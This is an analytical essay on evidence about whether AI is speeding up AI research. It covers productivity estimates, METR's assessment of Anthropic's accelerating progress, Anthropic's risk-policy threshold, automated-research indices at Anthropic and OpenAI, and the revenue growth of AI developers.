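| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding needed for 8× the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

Researchers use most of the time they save for other work when the elasticity is low. At high elasticities, they spend more of their time coding, so they need a smaller speed-up to produce the same amount of code.

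The estimate depends much more on what the extra code is worth. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which by itself would lower Kwa's figure to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines with AI, though the uncertainty was large. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much code and, after also adjusting for unimportant code, roughly twice as much research. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 to eight times the old level after AI was already writing most of the code.

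Some of the code may be useful but matter little, such as code that draws a chart of a project's tasks. People may also write more code than the research needs because AI has made coding fun. Kwa thinks it is less likely that AI helps enormously with a small amount of unimportant code and not at all with anything else, or that the group Anthropic counts as contributors has changed.

The true figure could also be higher. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the result would be 3.2 instead of 2.8. Code output was still growing, and may have been more than ten times the old level by the end of the quarter. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. Rush suggests there may be only 2.5 times as much real code after adjusting for wordy and low-value code. The simple formula then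 gives 1.6.

None of these figures is the speed-up of a laboratory, since research also needs computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses that the pace of AI research is proportional to

(speed of the researchers)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If researchers worked 2.8 times as fast with the same compute, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt considers exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible for researcher speed, which would give a range of 1.4 to 2.1 times. He also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not provide, so AI progress as a whole would be about 1.5 times as fast.

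Greenblatt guessed in spring 2026 that AI made Anthropic's employees about 1.55 times as fast. By his method, that speeds up AI progress by about 18%, within Amodei's range of 15–20%. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. The figures 4, 1.75 and 1.18 can therefore all fit his formula for the same company, but 1.18 is based on a lower estimate of how much AI helps each employee.

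A trial also leaves the rest of the organisation unchanged. If one developer in a team of fifty gets an AI agent, her colleagues can probably find time to check the extra code, but they may not be able to keep up if all fifty get one. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. In a Harvard study described in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, companies wrote 30% more code after adopting agents but did not complete measurably more tasks.

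The effect on the whole economy also depends on the size of the affected industry. If programming made up 3% of all spending, cutting its cost by 18% would raise economy-wide productivity by about 0.5% under Hulten's theorem. A national estimate would need similar figures for every other kind of work, as well as the share of workers who use AI. Trials cannot measure that share, because the researchers decide who may use AI and often pay for it.

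## Measurements of whether AI progress is accelerating

If AI is speeding up AI research by a large factor, models should be improving faster than they did a few years ago. Researchers can look for this in the test scores of released models. Since November 2026, there has also been evidence about models that Anthropic has not released.

Epoch AI's capabilities index covers released models. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later update, with data up to September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Growth in the best score therefore sped up in 2024 and has continued at nearly the same pace since.

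That steady pace supports the skeptics, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. Naam argues that progress keeps getting harder, and that developers need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to maintain their speed. If he is right, AI could be doing more and more of the work while the index rises in a straight line.

### Jumps, steeper lines and continuing acceleration

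Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and then rises by 30 in a single year. Several things could happen next:

| Points gained | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Steeper line | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Continuing acceleration | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

A new training method could cause a jump if it made every later model better by the same amount. If researchers started finding improvements twice as often and kept doing so, the trend line would be steeper. An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising. Total progress after two years is the same in all three cases, so one fast year is weak evidence for an explosion.

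Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. A curve that only fits random variation in past data does badly on this test.

Epoch applied the test to four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems). Progress sped up on the first three. A pair of straight lines fit these best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. But several curves that keep bending upwards fit almost as well on each measure, so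 Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Models may not have improved as quickly at work that is harder to check.

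The timing of the 2024 acceleration is also no evidence that AI caused it. Within a few months, developers let models use more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. People could have made both changes without help from AI.

### Why long time horizons are hard to measure

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A constant doubling time makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter. METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, gives very different doubling times depending on where the series starts:

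| Start of the series | Doubling time | Equivalent growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

In March METR corrected its calculations, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, so the recent trend is still much faster than the long-run one.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year and predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. The reason is that reinforcement learning started with a tiny share of the training budget, so developers could scale it up quickly at first. A tenfold increase adds only 9% to total training compute when that share is 1%, but requires five and a half times the total when it is 50%. Some of the recent growth may therefore have come from a rapid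 scale-up of reinforcement learning that developers can't sustain.

The longest time horizons are unreliable because a model has to fail some tasks before METR can tell where its limit is. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a time horizon of four hours and 49 minutes in METR's first estimate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the upper end of the uncertainty range was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from too little test data. By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considered any measurement above that unreliable with its existing tasks. Adding harder tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people to spend days on each one.

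*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tries to get around this limit by converting index scores into time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of about 12 hours. Mythos Preview, released two months later, scored high enough to imply another 2.86 doublings, or 87 hours, which is more than two working weeks. METR's lower bound of 16 hours is consistent with this estimate but doesn't confirm it. The conversion also assumes that the past relationship between index scores and time horizons holds for a model far beyond the tasks used to establish it.

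Eight months of progress in two months is four times the usual pace. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human work and did not share the details, so the jump was not clear evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Later models could show whether the jump was a one-off, but by November 2026 Anthropic had not released the three strongest of them.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

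From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's research from the inside to assess whether the company's progress had sped up, how much AI had contributed, and whether anything was about to slow that progress. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held around 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and received test scores for unreleased models, along with figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

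The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, the company made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also gives METR's results from other ways of analysing the data:

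| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |

At 1.1 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made a little over 13 months of progress in a year, which few people would call an acceleration. That figure falls outside the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the interval leaves out some of the uncertainty about how to do the calculation. METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Some of its staff disagreed. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR acknowledged both the disagreements and the team's uncertainty.

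The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR also had scores for three newer models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, and those scores continued the steeper trend. Anthropic's technical document for another model, Haiku 5.5, had reported a 1.7-times speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

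This makes a single jump less likely but doesn't rule one out, because a jump can make a line fitted to one year of data much steeper. Suppose an index rises steadily by 12 points a year, but also gains six points all at once in the middle of one year. The best-fitting straight line for that year rises by 21 points, 1.75 times the normal pace, even though progress was normal before and after the jump. Scores from several later models are the best protection against mistaking a jump for sustained acceleration, and METR had only three such scores that the public did not have.

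METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, the 1.9 is too high. For example, if its index appeared to rise by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year since, but the true earlier pace was 13.6 points, the acceleration would be 1.4. But if competitors' scores owe more to tuning, Anthropic's trend may be the better guide to what models can do.

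Reasoning models could also have raised the estimate. Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the earlier period includes almost a year without them. Epoch found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as others. Part of the acceleration since October 2025 may therefore come from comparing a period when Anthropic had reasoning models only part of the time with one when it had them throughout. METR lists an unusually slow start in 2023–2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

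The index consists of well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work could be slower. But Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. No outsider has audited Anthropic's figure. METR also thinks its index has sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world effects, so the direction of the index's error is unclear.

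The public index and METR's result are compatible. Epoch follows the best released model from any company, while METR followed only Anthropic and included models that nobody outside the company could use. Anthropic's progress could speed up while the public index kept rising at its old pace, especially if the company was catching up with a competitor or holding back its best models.

### How much of the speed-up AI explains

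METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute, but steady growth in compute should produce steady progress. At the historical rate of 4.5 index points per doubling, a company that triples its compute every year would gain about seven points a year from this alone. To gain 14 points in one year, it would have to increase its compute ninefold. METR had separate compute figures for different kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, so it could check for a change that the total might have hidden.

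METR's very uncertain guess is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the obvious alternatives, a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration but do not seem sufficient to explain why it lasted so long.

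That argument is weaker for a breakthrough than for hiring or data. Reasoning models sped up progress across the industry for well over a year without AI having to do the research. A new method can open up a long series of improvements that people can find themselves. METR may have had good evidence against this explanation in Anthropic's case, but the public cannot see the reasoning behind the 80%.

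If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and the guess that AI explains 80% of the increase is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of that 1.9, and progress without it would be about 1.18 times as fast as before. AI would then be making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would be otherwise, rather than 1.9 times. The same calculation gives roughly 1.4 and 2.1 for the ends of the confidence interval. The true effect would be slightly larger, because AI was already helping a little during the earlier period. It could be larger still if progress would have slowed without AI, as Naam's argument about rising difficulty implies.

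Anthropic's staff report far bigger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The answers came partly from informal polls on Slack. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

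Under Greenblatt's rough formula for Redwood Research, overall AI progress can speed up much less than individual researchers do. If every researcher worked 12 times as fast with the same compute, overall progress would be about three times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.6 times as fast, each researcher would have to work a little over three times as fast, which is not much above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026. Both figures are rough, so their agreement is not strong confirmation, but the 12-fold figure looks much too high.

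Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, rather than by contributing on its own. METR saw some signs that independent contributions would soon play a larger role.

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, and its view changed several times as it received more detail. The finding is still important because METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so METR expected that an acceleration would require some other input to grow a great deal. But a lack of visible obstacles does not show that the pace will keep rising. Anthropic could continue at twice its old speed for years without the feedback becoming strong enough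 to sustain an acceleration by itself.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the material on bottlenecks and on AI's share of the acceleration. METR could publish its general conclusions freely, and could disclose that there were redactions and which of its conclusions relied on the redacted material.

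METR writes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Another team with the same documents might reasonably have reached a different number. Outsiders cannot yet test whether the 80% should be closer to 50% or to 95%.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, responded on the day the assessment came out, in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up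 would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace.

McCandlish's agreement doesn't add much independent support, because he and METR were looking at the same data. Anthropic had reasons to favour either answer. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress may attract investors, but a large speed-up from AI would mean it had reached a limit in its own safety policy.

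### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring activity inside its own AI development. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it had not reached this threshold. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. But Anthropic had become less confident of this because models were scoring close to the maximum on its most concrete tests.

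METR also read a private version of the Risk Report, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

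METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR had similarly complained that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

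In September, after the Risk Report, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled compared with its own past. The two findings are compatible because METR's doubling includes causes other than AI, while Anthropic's statement concerns AI's contribution alone, which METR's central figures put at about 1.6 times. Any doubling due to AI may also have been too recent in September to count as sustained, since METR thinks that AI became the main cause only after late 2025, and some of the models behind its estimate did not finish training until September or October.

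Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold. She is probably right if the policy counts any doubling of the pace, whatever its cause. If AI must have caused the whole doubling, METR's central estimate is too low to meet the threshold, though its uncertainty range includes it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to define the threshold, and less about how fast Anthropic is moving.

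### Automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the same month, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" while people supervise. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so Claude's mistakes in judging research could affect both the work and the score.

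An increase in Claude's share of the work from under 1% to 26% does not necessarily make progress much faster. If Claude did 26% of all research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger because Claude also helps with research that people lead. It would be smaller if people spent a long time supervising, or if the automated projects were the least important ones. The index is compatible with METR's estimate, but neither figure can be calculated from the other.

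Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extended the trend in the index and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that later tasks will be as easy to automate as earlier ones. But companies usually automate the simplest projects first, and choosing which questions to study may be much harder to automate than running experiments. Six months of data, most of them rated by a model, cannot show where the curve will flatten.

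OpenAI's claim describes a milestone rather than a rate of progress. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), from Help Net Security, reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Handing over such a task might still save a person most of a day, but a system that needs this much help cannot run a research programme by itself. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028.

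The announcement also does not compare the milestone with earlier progress. OpenAI could have reached it on a steady trend, so the announcement does not show that the company's research has sped up in the way METR found at Anthropic.

### Naam's reading of OpenAI's data

Naam sees much less progress in OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks. He estimates that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes even as the models improved. He takes this as a sign that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness in research and that the feedback loop is weak.

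The success rate explains much of the gap between his figure and METR's time horizons of many hours. In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 completed tasks of almost five hours half the time, but its time horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A model can learn to finish some long tasks while still failing one short task in five, for example because it misreads an instruction or overlooks a file. Its 50% time horizon then rises while its 80% time horizon hardly changes.

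The tasks also differ. METR's have clear instructions and results that can be checked reliably, whereas a real research task may depend on a conversation from last week or on code that only one colleague understands. If Naam has read the data correctly, OpenAI's models had not become much more reliable at real research tasks. His reading is hard to reconcile with a strong claim of automated research, but it is compatible with OpenAI's more modest claim of an "intern", because people direct the intern's work and often step in.

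A low 80% time horizon limits how much work a company can hand over without checking, but it matters less when people stay involved. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours, an agent succeeds at it half the time, and checking the agent's answer takes 20 minutes. If the researcher tries the agent first and does the task by hand when it fails, the average time is two hours and 20 minutes, a saving of 42%. Models can therefore speed up research by assisting people, as Anthropic's staff described to METR, even if few tasks are safe to leave to them entirely.

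Naam and METR disagree about whether progress has sped up. Naam, writing in September, saw no sign of acceleration, and the public index supported him. METR's later evidence from unreleased models counts against this view in Anthropic's case, unless the company's slow start or the choice of tests explains most of the increase. Naam's separate claim, that the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself, could still be correct. To test it, researchers would need to see whether Anthropic's pace rises again with the next few models without a matching increase in compute and staff.

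## Revenue, prices and investment

Sales figures can show whether AI is becoming more useful without relying on test scores or a developer's confidential data. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model to score well on a test, but a company that pays for AI every month will probably stop if it gets nothing in return. Sales figures are also available within weeks of a quarter's end. Revenue matters to accelerationists for the further reason that it pays for chips, and more chips lead to better models.

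### What the companies have reported

Until autumn 2026, most public figures on AI developers' revenue came from company statements and leaks. Anthropic then gave much fuller accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. An auditor must check the annual accounts in such a prospectus, but a company can include unaudited figures for more recent months. The Commission does not vouch for either, though investors can sue if the figures are wrong.

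Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's annual figures, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* gives its latest run rate. OpenAI has postponed its share sale until 2027, so it has not had to publish comparable accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes OpenAI's quarterly figure to an unnamed person.

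| Revenue | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Annual accounts in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts in the prospectus |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Interim accounts in the amended prospectus |
| Anthropic, run rate on 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Company's own calculation, in a filing |
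| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of September 2026 | $50 billion or $70 billion | Conflicting press reports |

Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* gives two annual run rates for OpenAI, and the higher one, $70 billion, doesn't fit the quarterly total of $10 billion. It would mean sales of $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. Monthly sales in those two months would then have been lower than in the second quarter, so the $70 billion is either wrong or based on a different definition of revenue.

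The two companies also calculate revenue differently. Anthropic reports gross revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says this makes its sales look larger than those of companies that report net revenue. For example, if a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company that keeps $20, the developer's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $80. A combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI is therefore approximate.

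### Growth by company and by quarter

Todd added up the revenue of the leading developers, leaving out Google's Gemini because its sales are hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

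Suppose one company has sales of $20 billion that grow 3.5-fold a year, and another has sales of $10 billion that grow tenfold a year. Their combined sales grow 5.7-fold in the first year and 7.3-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

Todd asked in spring 2026 whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold once it had caught up with OpenAI and had less market share left to win. Anthropic's quarterly revenue is early evidence on this question. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) lists three of the quarters below. The others are calculated from totals for longer periods and a growth rate in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

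| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Growth slowed throughout 2025, surged for two quarters, and then fell back to its late-2025 rate. A forecaster who projected the 2025 slowdown forward would have badly underestimated the next six months, and one who did the same with the surge would have expected $28 billion in the third quarter of 2026, not $17 billion.

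Growth of 47% a quarter equals about 4.6-fold growth a year. OpenAI grew by nearly 50% in the same quarter, or almost fivefold a year. The two growth rates have therefore converged, as Todd thought they might, but at a rate above OpenAI's old trend. A single quarter can't show whether this will last.

The slowdown is sharper in run rates. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, or about 39% a month. It then grew by about 11% a month to $71 billion at the end of September, and by 14% in October. If it passes $90 billion by the end of December, it will have grown tenfold in 2026, with about a fivefold increase in the first five months and a twofold increase in the last seven.

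### How long such growth can last

OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion and Anthropic's of $81 billion total about $131 billion. World GDP last year was about 900 times that, at $118 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The table shows when revenue would reach various levels if it grew threefold a year (roughly OpenAI's older trend) or tenfold (Anthropic's).

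| Level of yearly revenue | At threefold growth | At tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of world GDP ($1.2 trillion) | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2027 |
| 10% of world GDP ($11.8 trillion) | End of 2030 | Autumn 2028 |
| All wages ($50 trillion, Patel's figure) | Spring 2032 | Spring 2029 |
| World GDP ($118 trillion) | Start of 2033 | Autumn 2029 |

Growth would have to slow long before the last row. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, AI adds about $11 trillion to American output in 2030. At tenfold growth, two companies' combined worldwide revenue would exceed that by the end of 2028, so growth could continue at that rate for at most about two more years, even on very optimistic assumptions. At threefold growth, revenue would reach the same level around the end of 2030, so that rate could continue for three or four years if AI's effects were as large as in that scenario.

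These dates depend far more on the growth rate than on the starting figure. Using $70 billion for OpenAI would bring them forward by less than two months. Twyman relates in *Daily AI Report from D.C* that the podcaster Rob Wiblin extrapolated Anthropic's growth rate from early 2026 and found that its revenue would equal world GDP in early 2028. Within months, the company's growth had slowed to a fraction of that rate.

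### Using revenue to forecast capabilities

The AI Futures Project uses revenue to estimate when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding, a milestone it calls the automated coder. Its model measures progress in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. The forecasters choose a level of revenue that would correspond to the milestone and extend the revenue trend to find when it reaches that level. They then use the effective compute projected for that date as the model's requirement for an automated coder.

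Revenue is one of the three methods that forecasters at the AI Futures Project trust most, alongside time horizons and coding uplift. In August 2026 the project described how it runs its model separately for each method and combines the weighted results.

In a simplified calculation where the milestone requires combined revenue of $1 trillion a year, today's $131 billion would reach that level in 22 months if it tripled every year. Raising the requirement to $3 trillion would add only a year. If revenue instead grew tenfold every year, it would reach $1 trillion in 11 months. Forecasters can therefore be quite wrong about the necessary revenue and still get a useful date, provided they are right about growth, which the quarterly figures show is hard to predict.

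Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post questioned whether revenue tracks capabilities. If several developers offer equally good models, competition can keep revenue low however capable the models become. Pilot projects and generous financing could also keep revenue rising while capabilities did not improve.

Slow diffusion causes a similar problem. A developer can multiply its sales by selling last year's model to companies that have not tried it, so revenue can grow quickly without any progress in AI. METR found that Anthropic's models were still improving about twice as fast as before in the months when the company's revenue growth fell by two thirds. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to the pace of research over such a short period.

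### Hanson's claim of a plateau

Hanson wrote in November 2026 that AI companies' revenue from customers had plateaued far below the level that could justify their spending. The latest figures show no plateau. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by $10 billion in October, more than its entire run rate at the start of the year, and OpenAI had its best quarter so far.

Anthropic's growth slowed, and people disagree about why. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* quotes a statement in the amended prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi instead points to competition from OpenAI and to several Claude models that customers disliked, and expects growth to pick up again with Opus 5.5. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because a company with more customers than it can serve should not lose much revenue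 when a few leave. But both are consistent with growing demand for AI as a whole.

Hanson's argument about spending is stronger. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur about $450 billion of this before December 2030, averaging a little over $100 billion a year. If its run rate stayed at $81 billion, revenue would not cover these bills, let alone salaries. If the run rate kept growing at October's pace, it would pass $100 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Both companies need their revenue to keep growing, so a real plateau would soon force them to cut spending on AI development.

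Hanson also argues that AI has made large gains mostly in coding and mathematics, and that even runaway progress in those fields would take decades to reach the rest of the economy. He notes that the world buys little mathematical consulting, so spectacular results in mathematics might not produce many sales.

Coding seems to be Anthropic's main business. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* credits Claude Code in particular for the company's growth, and HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* attributes much of its revenue to coding, but neither gives a percentage. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, customers also use Claude for research and analysis, and more than half of the Fortune 500 spend at least $100,000 a year on it. Having customers in many industries doesn't prove that they use Claude for many purposes,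 because a bank or a supermarket chain may be buying it mainly for its programmers.

Revenue from other work could be growing fast even if coding makes up a very large share of the total. If coding accounted for 80% of Anthropic's run rate, other work would still bring in about $16 billion a year, more than the whole company did at the end of 2025. Separate figures for coding and other work over several quarters would test Hanson's argument much better than the total does.

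### Value that revenue misses

Customers may gain far more from AI than they pay for it. Todd estimates that AI can do a one-hour coding task for 30 cents, while a person would charge $30. At that ratio, $1 billion of revenue would correspond to $100 billion of human work. The value to customers would be less than $100 billion, because many would never have paid $30 for the job.

Revenue also understates growth in use when prices fall. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026. If its average price had fallen by a third while revenue rose by half, customers would have bought 2.25 times as much. People who use a free chatbot add no subscription revenue, however much it helps them.

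Developers usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The price per token can mislead because customers care about finished work. Suppose a developer halves its price from $10 to $5 per million tokens, but its new agent uses a million tokens on a job where the old one used 200,000. The cost per attempt rises from $2 to $5. If the old agent succeeded once in ten attempts and the new one succeeds nine times in ten, the cost of a completed job falls from $20 to about $5.60.

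Todd also watches the price of renting chips, which should rise if AI can do more valuable work with them. The price had been falling by about 30% a year as chips improved, then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Anthropic's accounts also point to a shortage. In the third quarter, the company secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term deals, which it said cost significantly more than long-term contracts.

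However, the low price of renting chips gives skeptics an argument. Todd puts the rent of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at about $2 an hour, and estimates that it can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each could replace an office worker who costs $50 an hour, the chip would do $500 worth of work an hour, and companies short of chips would bid the rent up towards that amount. The low rent suggests that, at the margin, an AI worker was still worth far less than a person.

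### Sales that overstate value

Some revenue comes from customers who are only trying AI out. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. This makes trial spending less of a worry at Anthropic, because companies that had tried Claude and found it useless would have spent less. But some customers may have increased their budgets before they knew whether the work was useful.

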